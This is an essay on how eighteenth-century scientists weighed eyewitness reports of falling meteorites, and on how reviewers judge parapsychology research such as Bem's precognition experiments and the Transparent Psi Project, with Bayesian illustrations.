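On 13 September 1768, harvesters at Lucé, in the French province of Maine, heard thunderclaps and a loud hiss, although the sky was clear. They looked up and watched a stone come down in a field. When they reached it, half of it was under the soil, and it was too hot to lift. An abbé sent a piece to the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris, which asked three chemists to examine it. Marvin (2007) describes their work in *Ernst Florens Friedrich Chladni (1756–1827) and the origins of modern meteorite research*. The chemists found 55.5% "vitrifiable earth", 36% iron and 8.5% sulphur, and concluded that the stone was a sandstone rich in pyrite, a compound of iron and sulphur. They thought lightning had struck it where it lay and melted the surface too briefly to heat the inside.

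This theory explained the thunder, the heat and the stone's thin black crust, but not why several people had seen the stone fall from a clear sky. While they worked, the chemists received a very similar stone from Normandy, and inferred only that lightning was more likely to strike rocks containing pyrite. A third stone, from Artois, was essentially identical. The Academy was more open in its own published note than the chemists had been in their report. It remarked on how closely the three stones resembled one another and invited physicists to send in anything new on the subject.

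Popular accounts make the Academy sound much worse. According to Tes' *Meteorite mess*, Lavoisier, one of the three chemists, told his colleagues that stones cannot fall from the sky because there are none in it, and the Academy officially declared that anyone who claimed to have seen one fall was deranged. Neither statement appears in Marvin's detailed account. Lavoisier was then a newcomer and the junior member of a committee that analysed the stone and reached the wrong conclusion.

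The sociologist Ron Westrum, in *Science and Social Intelligence about Anomalies* (1978), used the controversy to study how scientists treat reports from people who are not scientists. Westrum contrasts the Lucé report with one that the Academy received in 1771 about a great fireball over England and France. Some witnesses thought the fireball had covered 180 miles in four seconds. Jean-Baptiste Le Roy, who wrote the 1771 report, allowed it ten seconds to get a more believable speed, but he did not doubt that the event had happened. Fireballs are visible over thousands of square miles, so scientists saw them too, whereas falling stones were seen by whoever happened to be in the field where they landed.

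On 24 July 1790 a fireball exploded over south-western France, and stones fell on several villages around Barbotan. A scholar named Saint-Amans heard the story, thought it absurd and demanded an official statement. To his surprise he got one, signed by the mayor and stating that at least 300 citizens had witnessed the fall. He took it as further proof that country people will believe anything. His friend Pierre Bertholon, who edited a scientific journal, lamented that a whole municipality had certified "an apparently false fact, a physically impossible phenomenon".

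Saint-Amans had asked for better evidence and then held it against the witnesses when they supplied it. If 300 signatures prove only that 300 people are credulous, then no number of witnesses could have changed his mind. Another journal, *La Décade*, at least offered an alternative explanation in 1796. It suggested that a fireball stuns people and makes them think it has burst all around them, so they run to look, find some blackish stone and conclude that it has just fallen. This was reasonable, and someone could test it by checking whether the stones matched the local rocks.

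### From Chladni's book to Howard's analyses

Ernst Chladni, a German physicist known for his research on sound, had also trained as a lawyer. In 1793, after a colleague suggested that fireballs might come from outside the atmosphere, he spent three weeks in the library at Göttingen collecting old reports. His book of 1794 listed 18 falls of stone or iron, from about AD 56 to 1785. Witnesses from different centuries and countries repeatedly described the same details, such as a violent thunderclap in a clear sky, a black crust, a smell of sulphur and a stone too hot to touch. Chladni concluded that they were telling the truth, and that the stones came from space and made fireballs on the way down.

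Agreement of this kind is evidence only if the witnesses were not all repeating one traditional story. There was a traditional story that stones came down with lightning, but people repeating it should have described storms, and many of Chladni's witnesses described fine weather. An English bishop who reported a later fall near Siena added a "most violent thunder-storm", which nobody else mentioned and which Marvin thinks he imagined. Reports of clear skies are therefore a better sign of independent observation than reports of thunderclaps.

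Chladni took much of his best evidence from Andreas Stütz, a curator in Vienna who drew the opposite conclusion from it. Stütz had found the sworn testimony of seven people about a mass of iron that fell in Croatia in 1751. Their artless manner, agreement and lack of any motive to lie impressed him, and he granted that "something real" probably lay behind the story. But he thought it unpardonable for an educated person of his own time to believe that iron fell from heaven, and suggested that lightning had produced the metal from iron oxide. Stütz considered the testimony fairly but still reached the wrong conclusion, because he gave a fall such a low prior probability that almost any other explanation looked better.

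German reviewers disliked Chladni's book, partly because they regarded old eyewitness reports as folk tales. He had not yet seen a meteorite fall or examined one. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the meteorite researcher Matthieu Gounelle points out another weakness, that Chladni had never visited the site of a fall to interview witnesses. One of the iron masses in the book later proved to be man-made, but the eight eighteenth-century falls in it have all turned out to be genuine.

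On 16 June 1794, two months after Chladni's book appeared, hundreds of stones fell near Siena, a university city of almost 30,000 people, where educated people could not easily ignore them. Ambrogio Soldani, a professor of mathematics there, collected numerous statements, examined 19 of the stones and published a 288-page book within three months. The evidence varied in quality. Edward King's 1796 tract *Remarks Concerning Stones Said to Have Fallen from the Clouds* cites a traveller who had watched the burning cloud himself but had only been "assured" that a stone landed at a farmer's feet. Local people were also selling fakes to English tourists. Even so, Marvin finds that nobody in Italy afterwards disputed that stones had fallen. People argued about the cause, and many suspected Vesuvius, which was more than 200 miles away and had begun to erupt 18 hours earlier.

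Vesuvius was an unlikely source of the 56-pound stone that landed about 30 feet from a labourer at Wold Cottage in Yorkshire on 13 December 1795. The landowner obtained sworn statements from three witnesses and exhibited the stone in London for a shilling a visit. Joseph Banks, the president of the Royal Society, acquired a sample and saw that it resembled the stones from Siena. When a letter from India described similar stones that had fallen near Benares in 1798, Banks asked the chemist Edward Howard to analyse them.

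Howard compared stones from Siena, Wold Cottage, Benares and Tabor in Bohemia, and published his results in 1802. His colleague Jacques-Louis de Bournon picked each stone apart under a magnifying glass so that Howard could test the ingredients separately. All four contained the same kind of globules, an unusual iron sulphide and grains of iron alloyed with nickel. No known rock from the earth's crust had this composition. Several masses of iron found far from any mine or volcano also contained nickel.

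These results corroborated the witnesses in the strict sense, because a stone's composition does not depend on the honesty or eyesight of the person who picked it up. Suppose the witnesses were all mistaken and had each picked up an odd-looking local stone, and that as many as one in 20 such stones had this composition. The chance that the other three would match the first is one in 8,000. If the stones had really fallen, a match would be likely but not certain, because meteorites vary and Howard was lucky that all four of his were the most common type. Someone could still say that lightning always strikes this kind of rock, but they would have to explain why nobody had found any such rock in Yorkshire or Tuscany.

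Westrum judges that the evidence of 1772, when the Academy's chemists completed their report, differed from that of 1801 "only in quantity", and that scientists had learned to make better use of it. This seems unfair to the Academy, because its chemists had analysed their stone whole and a quantitative test for nickel appeared only in 1797. Saint-Amans compared his own Barbotan stones with Howard's descriptions and found they matched. In a letter that Westrum quotes, he was still not convinced, but he now thought people must suspend judgment on such reports, however absurd they seemed. Others still rejected such reports, including the French mineralogist Eugène Patrin, who complained that the people who had seen the stones fall were not even named, and that thousands of witnesses of that sort had certified thousands of absurdities.

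### Biot at L'Aigle

On 26 April 1803, early in the afternoon, about 3,000 stones fell near L'Aigle in Normandy. The French government sent Jean-Baptiste Biot, a young physicist, to investigate. Biot had already declared that he believed in falling stones, and he favoured the idea that they came from volcanoes on the moon, but he investigated in a way that could have proved him wrong.

Biot first tested the explanation that the stones were local. Cambridge University Press' *Jean Baptiste Biot founder of the scientific study of meteorites* (2021) reports that he examined the district's minerals and manufactured objects before he took statements. Linda Hall Library's *Jean Baptiste Biot* adds that he searched the area, including its factories, for anything resembling the stones, and found nothing. Finding a slag heap full of black lumps would have made the theory in *La Décade* look much stronger.

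Biot deliberately questioned dozens of people from different walks of life, including coachmen, travellers, clergymen and professional people. A rumour might have shaped the stories of one village or congregation, but it was less likely to have reached a coachman passing through. He could also compare reports from different distances, and witnesses who had never met described parts of the same event in the right order. According to a Victorian article reproduced by Dickens Journals Online, people around Caen, Falaise, Alençon and other towns saw a brilliant ball of fire cross the sky, and moments later people in L'Aigle heard the explosion.

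Biot also connected the testimony to the stones themselves. At the Château de Fontenil, the concierge told him that a large one had landed in the courtyard and let him take a piece. Linda Hall Library's *Scientist of the Day* reproduces the map Biot published, the first ever printed of the area over which a meteorite fall had scattered its stones. Biot's stones were all of one kind, foreign to the region, and were spread over a single area where witnesses said they had come down. If frightened people had merely been picking up whatever black stones they noticed, the stones should have varied in kind and matched the local rock.

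His report convinced nearly everyone who still doubted that stones fall. The Swiss geologist Guillaume-Antoine DeLuc, who had insisted that the Wold Cottage stone had lain in its hole for centuries, changed his mind very reluctantly. The report did not settle where the stones came from, although people often credit it with that. Scientists continued to argue that they formed in the atmosphere or came from the moon until about 1860, and proved only in the 1950s that meteorites come from within the solar system.

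The best-known remark about the controversy concerns a later fall, at Weston, Connecticut, in December 1807, which two Yale professors reported on. The Geophysical Institute's *Early UFO Skeptics* repeats the story that President Thomas Jefferson found it easier to suppose that "two Yankee professors would lie" than that stones had fallen from the sky. The story is probably apocryphal, since no record of the remark is known from Jefferson's lifetime. He was much more careful in a letter of February 1808 to Daniel Salmon, who had offered him a piece of a fallen stone. Jefferson wrote that people should not deny whatever they cannot explain, but that facts unlike anything in the known laws of nature need "proofs proportioned to their difficulty". Five years after L'Aigle he was still doubtful, but he asked for evidence and did not accuse anyone of lying.

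### Which doubts were reasonable

Scientists before 1800 knew of no way for a stone to get into the sky except a volcano or a hurricane, and neither seemed likely in most of the cases. Isaac Newton had argued that the space between the planets must be almost empty, because any matter filling it would slow the planets down. That was a good reason for a low prior probability, but it did not justify Bertholon's word "impossible", which leaves no room for evidence. A few scattered stones would hardly slow the planets. Chladni replied that denying the existence of small bodies in space was as arbitrary as asserting it.

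The mathematician Lacroix, whom Westrum quotes, held that a report must be false if a complete list of physical causes contains none that could produce the event. But it is hard to know that such a list is complete. Westrum thinks many scientists became readier to listen because of the theory that the stones came from lunar volcanoes, which Pierre-Simon Laplace raised in 1802. The German astronomer Wilhelm Olbers had calculated that a stone leaving the moon at about 8,000 feet per second would escape its gravity, and a volcano seemed able to throw one that fast. The theory was wrong, but it was still a good reason to raise the prior probability that stones fall from the sky, because it showed that the lack of an explanation might be temporary.

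Folklore gave scientists a different reason for doubt. People across Europe kept "thunderstones", which they believed had come down with lightning. Norwegian peasants thought the stones would help women in labour. Westrum describes an eighteenth-century scholar who sorted thunderstones into fossils, prehistoric tools, and stones that looked like pyrite with a black crust, which he left to the chemists. He was right about the fossils and tools, and some of the other stones were meteorites. The mistaken beliefs about fossils and tools were fair evidence of how false reports arise, so scientists could reasonably lower the likelihood ratio when someone produced an old stone with a story attached. Those mistakes had much less bearing on reports from harvesters who had watched a stone land that afternoon and found it hot.

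The weakest reason for rejecting the reports was the low standing of the witnesses. A reviewer of King's tract refused to admit the evidence of "a few peasants or women", and DeLuc blamed the excitement over Wold Cottage on an ignorant labourer. Most people outdoors in the countryside are country people, so most reports would come from them whether or not stones fell. Their occupation was therefore no evidence either way unless it also made them worse at noticing a stone hit the ground. Scientists had one better argument, that they could not check what a labourer had seen, but this was a reason to examine the stone, as Howard did.

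It was therefore reasonable to doubt the Lucé report in 1769, and the Academy was right to ask for more information. By 1796 the Academy had received three very similar stones from separate sources, a mayor had certified that at least 300 people saw the fall at Barbotan, and a professor had documented the fall at Siena. Scientists could still doubt that the stones came from space, but there was too much evidence to dismiss the reports with a joke.

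### Reports that never arrived

In 1759 John Pringle, later president of the Royal Society, gave another reason for disbelief. He had found no "well-vouched instance" of a meteor reaching the ground, and thought that if any had, strong evidence would have turned up long before. Westrum points out that scientists who reasoned like this were inconsistent, because they distrusted the public's reports of strange events but assumed that such reports would reach them if the events were real.

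One report should already have reached Pringle, because the Royal Society's own journal had published it in 1718. In it, Henry Barham described a fiery meteor he had seen strike the earth in Jamaica around 1700. Another report might have reached Pringle if not for ridicule. In 1755 five shepherds in southern Italy saw a stone fall and took it to the Prince of Tarsia, who told the scholar Domenico Tata. Tata could hardly keep from laughing, but he asked for the stone and a statement from the witnesses, and was impressed when both arrived. His friends warned him that if he published, he would be attacked by the learned and, worse, the half-learned. As Westrum relates, he kept silent for 39 years, until the fall at Siena. William Bingley, an Irishman, had two pieces of a stone that fell in 1779, but he reported it only in 1796, after others had published.

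The effect on Pringle's argument can be large. Suppose that witnesses had seen 30 falls, and that each had a one in ten chance of reaching him in a well-attested form. The chance that he would hear of none is then 0.9 to the 30th power, or about 4%, so hearing nothing would be about 24 times more probable if stones never fell than if they did. Now suppose that fear of ridicule cut each report's chance to one in a hundred. The chance of hearing nothing rises to 74%, which makes it only about 1.4 times more probable if stones never fell. Pringle would have had almost no evidence against falling stones, and could not have known this without asking how witnesses were treated.

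Westrum calls Pringle's assumption very reasonable, because news of less peculiar events probably would have got through. That is a fair defence of Pringle, but not of the people who ridiculed witnesses. Even after scientists accepted that meteorites were real, some people hid their finds to avoid embarrassment, as the meteorite hunter H. H. Nininger found in the twentieth century. Incomplete searches can also lead to underestimates. Estimates of the material from one Texas fall rose from 68 pounds to 1,500.

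### What a fair count would include

One objection is that people tell this story because the witnesses were right. The same old books that described falling stones also described rains of blood, milk, wool and flesh. Scientists who ignored all such reports would usually have been correct. If they were right about 995 reports in 1,000, they would still seem to have always been wrong to someone who had heard only of the other five. Westrum warns against generalising from one case, though advocates of sea serpents and of unidentified objects in the sky often cite this one.

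To judge the policy of doubt, a historian would need a list of reports chosen without regard to how they turned out, such as every strange event reported to the Paris Academy between 1750 and 1800. The historian would then count how many of the true reports the Academy accepted and rejected, and do the same for the false ones. The historian would also need to estimate how much harm each kind of mistake did and how much work checking would have taken. Even then, a single total could mislead, because some reports are much easier to check than others.

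Suppose, using invented figures, that we lose 1 unit by checking a report and 300 by dismissing a true one, and that checking always gives the right answer.

| Kind of report | Number | Number true | Cost of checking all | Loss from dismissing all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witness supplies an object | 100 | 4 | 100 | 1,200 |
| Witness supplies only a story | 900 | 1 | 900 | 300 |

Dismissing all 1,000 reports loses 1,500 units, and checking them all takes 1,000. Checking only those that come with an object takes 100 units and loses another 300 by missing one true report, for a total of 400. So a policy of doubt could be right for most strange reports but wrong for reports of falling stones, because those witnesses could often produce a stone.

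The historian would also have to keep doubt separate from ridicule. Little is lost when a scientist wrongly disbelieves a report but files it, because someone can look at it again. Ridicule removes reports from the list before anyone can count them. The record also has gaps because museums often lost their specimens or threw them away. Tata put the shepherds' stone in a glass case in a public library, where it began to crumble. By a later visit it was gone, and he suspected that a custodian had wanted the case for something better. Cataloguers now list that fall as doubtful.

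## How scientists review research on telepathy and precognition

Nobody had recorded how the harvesters at Lucé made their observations, but scientists who publish an experiment are expected to describe their method, so that reviewers can judge it separately from the result. Researchers have tested whether reviewers do this by sending them manuscripts that were identical except for their results. Research on telepathy and precognition (knowledge of the future gained by other than ordinary means) is a severe test of whether reviewers can separate the two, because most scientists think neither phenomenon exists.

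### The same manuscript with different results

Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, sent a short manuscript to 75 referees who had reviewed for the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*. The journal promoted the use of rewards to change behaviour, so he assumed that its referees would prefer results that favoured rewards. The manuscript described an invented experiment in which preschool children won toys for solving puzzles. Weeks after the prizes stopped, the experimenters checked whether the children had lost interest. The manuscript had five versions, all with the same introduction and method. Mahoney swapped two sets of data so that the rewarded children did best in one version and worst in another. A third version had no results, and the other two had ambiguous results with a discussion that favoured one side or the other.

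The 67 referees who replied gave these average ratings. For the recommendation, 0 meant reject, 2 major revisions, 4 minor revisions and 6 accept.

| Average rating, from 0 to 6 | Results favoured rewards | Results went against rewards | No results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the topic | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Method | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Recommendation | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 |

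Referees who saw no results made recommendations about as favorable as those who saw welcome results, which suggests that most of the bias was a penalty for unwelcome results. The ambiguous versions received even lower average recommendations, 0.5 and 1.4, so the referees seem to have disliked unclear data more than unwelcome results.

The manuscript also contained a mistake that Mahoney had overlooked. It said that the experimenters had divided eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. Only 3 of the 12 referees who read the welcome results pointed this out, compared with 10 of the 14 who read the unwelcome ones. As in Kelly's defence of extra scrutiny, the hostile referees had found a real fault, but most of the friendly ones had missed it. Suppose 100 papers on each side of a dispute contained such a mistake, and journals rejected every paper in which a referee noticed it.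 About 75 flawed papers would appear on the welcome side and 29 on the other. An unbiased reader who treated all published papers alike would still inherit the referees' bias.

Mahoney had no group of referees who opposed rewards, so his experiment can't show whether the two sides are equally biased. It did show that referees' ratings are unreliable. Referees expected their ratings of the method to agree with their colleagues' at 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement, but the actual figure was 0.03. With so little agreement, an author who gets one harsh review would find it hard to tell prejudice from bad luck.

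Reviewers can also favour one result when they have no theory to defend. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises a trial in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals read a report that either found a difference between treatments or found none. They were more likely to recommend the version that found a difference, gave its methods higher scores and found fewer errors in it. That preference can't explain Mahoney's result, though, because both of his clear-cut versions reported a difference between the groups.

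Expectations can even affect how scientists read a graph. In *How prior and p-value heuristics are used when interpreting data* (2023), Hermer and colleagues showed 623 biology researchers ambiguous scatterplots and changed only the labels. The researchers saw a stronger relationship when the labels led them to expect one, although the most experienced were less affected. A biologist may reasonably be more confident that an expected relationship exists, but the labels don't change how scattered the dots are. Researchers who see a stronger pattern because they expect it, and then treat that pattern as support for the expectation, are counting the expectation twice.

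### Believers and sceptics judge a telepathy experiment

Jonathan Koehler's two 1993 studies separated the effect of a reader's beliefs from the quality of the research. The first used advanced graduate students in the sciences. MacCoun (1998) reports in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* that Koehler gave participants weak or strong beliefs about two fictitious issues, then showed them studies of high or low quality. Participants rated studies that agreed with these beliefs more favourably, especially if the beliefs were strong. Since the issues were fictitious, the students presumably had no prior commitments to defend, so expectation alone may be enough to produce the bias.

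For the second study, ersby (2013) reports in *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs*, Koehler sent materials to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics who belonged to parapsychological and sceptical organisations. About 74 of the parapsychologists (38%) and 39 of the sceptics (30%) replied. They judged an invented ganzfeld experiment, in which one person tries to send an image by telepathy to another, who has halved ping-pong balls over the eyes and hears soft static. Versions of the experiment differed in whether it was well or badly designed, for instance in how it separated the sender from the receiver, and in whether its result was positive or negative.

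Sceptics and parapsychologists both rated the experiment higher when they agreed with its result. Sceptics did this more, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.10) and the sample included few sceptics, so this doesn't show that sceptics are generally more biased.

A larger effect among sceptics might also be reasonable if they were surer of their position. As in the death-penalty calculation, assume everyone thinks that 80% of studies are sound. A sceptic who gives telepathy a 1% chance should then think a study 7% likely to be sound if it found telepathy and 89% likely if it didn't. For a parapsychologist who is 90% sure of telepathy, the figures should be 88% and 44%. The gap is nearly twice as large for the sceptic, although both have followed the same rule.

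Koehler argued that a Bayesian could defend much of what he found. MacCoun explains that this defence holds only if readers judge the strength of the evidence soundly. Koehler also found that agreement between a study's results and readers' beliefs affected their general ratings of quality more than their judgments of specific features, such as how the experimenters had randomised. Readers who suspected a hidden flaw would show roughly this pattern, but their suspicion can't justify any effect on their judgments of the specific features.

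MacCoun thinks that much of the bias lies in how people judge the strength of evidence, whatever their prior beliefs. He also separates the standard of proof from judgments of how strong the evidence is. By this reasoning, an editor may reject a borderline paper on telepathy because she thinks publishing a false claim would do unusual harm, but she should not call its randomisation poor if she would have accepted it in a study of memory.

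Resch, Ernst and Garrow (2000) tested reviewers of medical research in a similar way. Times Higher Education reported that advocates of alternative medicine had complained that editors would not consider even their rigorous work. The researchers wrote a methodologically sound report of a fictitious obesity trial in two versions. Ernst explains in *Are reviewers biased against unconventional therapies?* that the versions were identical except for the treatment, which was conventional in one and unconventional in the other. Among 141 usable replies, the odds of a favourable rating for the paper's importance were about three times as high for the conventional version. The margin of error was wide, running from almost no difference to a factor of eight, and the researchers thought the bias was probably too small to keep good work out of journals.

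Green objected in *Biased Reviewers?* that the trial did not account for whether the unconventional treatment had any scientific rationale. This is a fair reason not to call the whole difference prejudice. If a treatment has no plausible way of working, a positive result is more likely to be a fluke, and a reviewer can reasonably consider it less important. But the lack of a rationale would not excuse giving the same method a lower score.

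### Bem's nine experiments

In 2011 the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, a leading journal in its field, published *Feeling the Future* by Daryl Bem, a psychologist at Cornell University. The paper reported nine experiments, with more than 1,000 participants, on whether future events can influence people in the present. In the first, 100 people guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid a picture. The computer chose the position only after they had guessed. They were right 53.1% of the time when the picture was erotic, but did no better than chance with other pictures. In another experiment, people remembered words better if they were going to practise them afterwards.

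Eight of the nine experiments gave statistically significant results, meaning their p-values were below 0.05. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no effect. Psychologists routinely accepted less surprising claims on this kind of evidence, so they had to explain why they would not accept this one.

In *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues argued that precognition has a very low prior probability. Nobody knows of an organ or physical process that could produce it, and natural selection ought to have favoured any animal that had it. They also took the fact that casinos make a profit as evidence against it. A gambler who could foresee the colour at roulette 53.1% of the time, starting with 100 euros and betting 10 at a time, would have a 48.6% chance of reaching a million before going broke,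 even after the house's advantage.

For illustration, they set the prior at one in a hundred million million million. A flawless experiment with a likelihood ratio of 19 would raise the probability of precognition to only 19 in a hundred million million million. But because the prior isn't zero, sixteen independent experiments of the same strength would make precognition more likely than not, provided that no shared flaw could have produced all the results.

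The second answer was that Bem's evidence was much weaker than it looked. The first experiment tested erotic, neutral, negative, positive and romantic pictures. If a researcher tries five kinds of picture and would report success with any of them, the chance of at least one false success at the 5% level is about 23%. Wagenmakers and colleagues found similar signs of exploration in other experiments. One tested men and women separately, although Bem said that earlier research had shown no systematic sex difference. They did not object to exploring data, which Bem had openly recommended to students, but a hypothesis drawn from one set of data has to be tested on new data.

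Wagenmakers and his colleagues also argued that p-values exaggerate evidence, because they measure only how improbable the data would be by chance, not how probable they would be if precognition existed. People in the first experiment guessed right in 828 of 1,560 erotic trials. This result is about 19 times more probable if precognition produces a success rate of exactly 53.1% than if people are guessing by chance. But nobody had predicted that rate. If every rate between 50% and 100% is treated as equally likely beforehand, the result is only about 1.2 times more probable with precognition than by chance, because most of those rates would produce many more correct guesses. Wagenmakers and his colleagues analysed the nine experiments with a test that allows for this uncertainty and found that the evidence was almost always too weak to favour either side.

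In *Must Psychologists Change the Way They Analyze Their Data?*, Bem, Utts and Johnson replied that their critics had chosen an unrealistic prior distribution, and that a more reasonable one yielded strong evidence for precognition. The disputed prior concerned how large the effect would be if it existed, which is separate from how likely it is to exist. Bem and his co-authors expected a small effect, as is common in psychology. Their assumption raises the likelihood ratio for the first experiment alone from 1.2 to about 3.5. According to Bayesian Spectacles' *Yes, Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, the critics answered that their conclusions held up under other assumptions. Expecting small effects seems sensible, but it doesn't correct for the number of hypotheses Bem may have tried.

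A reader could accept either of the critics' two answers without the other. The low prior probability they gave precognition would be irrelevant to a study of memory, but their statistical criticism would apply to one that used the same methods. The critics pointed out that their test did not depend on how likely they thought precognition was, so they did not count its improbability twice.

The critics' case also depended on the statistical criticism more than their illustration suggests. Suppose a reader gives precognition one chance in a million, and Bem's eight successful experiments were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 19 in its favour. The reader should then put the odds at about 17,000 to 1 in favour of precognition. Anyone who started from that estimate and still disbelieved Bem had to think something was wrong with the experiments, and needed to find out what.

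### The replications

*Raising the value of research studies in psychological science* (Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues, 2023) mentions two student theses, with 106 and 208 participants, that repeated Bem's first experiment without a significant result. Wagenmakers and others preregistered a replication, publishing their plan before collecting data, and their results favoured chance. Bem objected that they had used unsuitable pictures. FORRT's *Feeling the future*, a record of attempts to repeat Bem's work, also lists failures, including *Examining implicit beliefs in a replication attempt of a time-reversed priming task* (Schlitz and Delorme, 2021), which examined the influence of experimenters' beliefs.

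These failures did not end the argument, because the believers had evidence of their own. Bem and colleagues combined 14 studies that used rewards like those in the first experiment, and 11 leaned towards precognition. Each side could say the other's studies were faulty.

Kekecs and colleagues had both sides agree on the experiment in advance. Their Transparent Psi Project recruited 29 experts, including Bem, of whom 15 favoured his interpretation and 14 opposed it. The panel approved the method after two rounds of review and also approved a written conclusion for each possible outcome, so nobody could reinterpret the result later.

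The project guarded against misconduct as well as mistakes. Experimenters had to film a practice session to show that they could follow the instructions. The data went straight to a public website where anyone could watch them accumulate, and outside auditors checked the software and the procedure. The researchers would declare a result only if four statistical tests agreed.

Ten laboratories tested 2,115 people, who guessed correctly in 49.89% of 37,836 erotic trials. At Bem's original rate, they would have made about 1,200 more correct guesses, while chance alone typically shifts the total by about 100. The researchers calculated that their result was 72 times more probable if people were guessing at random than if they were beating chance. A reader who had been 99% sure that this experiment could detect precognition should now be about 58% sure, and one who had been undecided should now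 be about 1% sure.

Some parapsychologists suggest that gifted people score above chance and sceptics score below it, and the two cancel out. If so, people who did well on the odd-numbered trials should also have done well on the even-numbered ones. The project found almost no correlation between the two sets of trials (0.03). It could still have missed a success rate only slightly above chance, such as 50.2%, and the researchers did not claim to have disproved precognition. They concluded that Bem's original finding was probably an artefact.

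Replication Index's *Why the Journal of Personality and Social Psychology Should Retract Article* (2018) goes further by treating the project's result as indirect confirmation that Bem got his results through questionable research practices. The replication makes that more likely, but it can't show how the original result came about. The signs of exploration in Bem's paper are better evidence. A journal that retracted the paper because of them would also have to consider what to do about other papers with the same signs.

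### Stricter rules for everyone

Wagenmakers and colleagues said that many studies in experimental psychology had the same flaws as Bem's. They had looked for flaws in his paper because they didn't believe its conclusion, which is differential scrutiny. But they also asked all experimental psychologists to change their methods, so their criticism was not an isolated demand for rigor.

Parapsychology can show how often scientific methods produce false results. A post on Slate Star Codex Abridged observes that parapsychologists find evidence for psychic phenomena about as easily as other scientists find evidence for ordinary ones. If there are no psychic phenomena, all of that evidence comes from error and bias, and similar methods must be producing false findings in other fields.

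The same faults are harder to notice in a field where some of the effects are real. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, half of them true, and detect 80% of the true ones. If 5% of the false hypotheses also pass, about 6% of the positive findings are wrong. If looser methods let 20% of the false hypotheses pass, 20% of the positive findings are wrong, but most are still right and it is hard to tell which are which. If all 1,000 hypotheses are false, the looser methods produce 200 apparent discoveries, and a sceptic who is sure that none of them can be real has a strong reason to look for the fault.

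Many journals and researchers responded with rules that apply to every subject, including preregistration, open data and Registered Reports, in which a journal reviews a study's plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the result. Kekecs and colleagues say the debate over Bem's paper had a defining influence on these reforms. Registered Reports are a form of blinded evaluation, and Mahoney suggested something similar in 1977. According to Kekecs and colleagues, the *European Journal of Parapsychology* tried an early version in the 1970s, long before the idea reached mainstream psychology.

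Distrusting all studies equally also fails, because it penalises sound studies along with bad ones. Kekecs and colleagues describe a project in which researchers predicted whether 21 published social science findings would replicate. For the findings that did replicate, an average of 26% of the forecasters had thought failure at least as likely as success. The new rules are more useful because they let a careful researcher show that a particular study deserves belief.

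### Whether psychic claims need a higher standard

Some sceptics openly ask for stronger evidence from parapsychology than from other fields. In *Are Different Standards Warranted to Evaluate Psi?*, Williams quotes the psychologist Richard Wiseman, who agreed that by the standards of any other science "remote viewing is proven" but thought the paranormal needed higher standards. In 1951 Donald Hebb said that J. B. Rhine's card-guessing experiments had produced enough evidence to convince psychologists on almost any other issue, and he called his own refusal to accept it prejudice in the literal sense.

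One reason for this attitude is that telepathy and precognition have a low prior probability. Another is that the reported effects are small, so a small bias is enough to produce the same results. If a drug cures 90% of patients who would otherwise have died, a few mistakes in the records won't change the conclusion. But if people guess right 53% of the time when chance is 50%, a bias of three percentage points would account for the whole effect. This is a reason for stricter controls in research on any small effect, including many in ordinary psychology and medicine.

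Williams complains that sceptics keep changing what they ask for. In 1986 the sceptic Ray Hyman and the parapsychologist Charles Honorton agreed on rules for future ganzfeld experiments. They wrote that if a variety of investigators kept getting significant results under these rules, a genuine anomaly would exist. In 1994 Bem and Honorton reported a 32% success rate in experiments that followed the rules, compared with 25% expected by chance. Sceptics who combined 30 later studies found no significant effect, but parapsychologists found one after adding 10 more. By 1996 Hyman doubted whether any science should accept a phenomenon on statistical evidence alone. Other critics asked for larger effects or practical applications.

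Asking for practical applications is a poor test, because an effect can be real but have no practical use. Hyman's change of mind may have been honest, since people sometimes discover weaknesses in rules they once accepted. But if a critic can always add a condition after seeing the results, parapsychologists cannot know what would count as success. Williams also points out that a vague standard discourages other researchers from entering the field, and that demands for very large studies are hardest for researchers with little funding to meet.

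Williams is less convincing when he says, in Bayesian terms, that a scientist who thinks psychic phenomena contradict classical physics will keep giving them a low probability whatever the data. This is true only if the scientist starts with a prior of zero or refuses to give the data their full weight. Some critics have reasoned in one of these ways. The physicist Hermann von Helmholtz said that even the evidence of his own senses would not convince him of telepathy. C. E. M. Hansel dismissed successful experiments because fraud or error was possible, without showing that either had occurred. How much the possibility of fraud matters depends on how common fraud is, as with collusion among Babbage's witnesses.

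The Transparent Psi Project is a good answer to Williams's complaint. Its standard was higher than psychologists usually demand, but sceptics and believers had agreed to it beforehand, and the project could have produced a result in favour of precognition. Its authors think that research on extrasensory perception should probably meet the highest possible standards, and they recommend the same safeguards throughout the biomedical and social sciences.

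### Findings against a researcher's own theory

Most leaders of the project's laboratories had little belief in the paranormal, so they had expected its result. Eidels (2023), in *Prior beliefs and the interpretation of scientific results*, a response to the project, asks whether readers should take researchers' prior beliefs into account. He imagines two scientists, Alex and Bea, who have spent years defending rival theories, A and B respectively. Each reports an experiment that supports A. Eidels thinks it seems unfair to treat equally rigorous studies differently, but he finds something compelling in Bea's result, which goes against her own theory. He leaves the question open.

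The answer depends on how the two scientists treat results they dislike. Suppose an experiment supports the true theory 80% of the time, and each scientist turns half of the unwelcome results into welcome ones by trying another analysis.

| Who reports support for theory A | Probability of the report if A is true | Probability of the report if B is true | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| An impartial scientist | 80% | 20% | 4 |
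| Alex, who favours A | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Bea, who favours B | 40% | 10% | 4 |

Bea's report is stronger evidence than Alex's, but no stronger than an impartial scientist's. A reader inclined to give her extra credit should usually take some away from Alex instead. Bea would deserve extra credit if she had checked the unwelcome result with unusual care. If she caught half of the mistaken results that favoured A, for example, her ratio would rise to 8. The behaviour of Mahoney's referees suggests that people do find more errors in results they dislike. But a scientist may also gain attention by publicly changing sides, and readers would need to allow for that.

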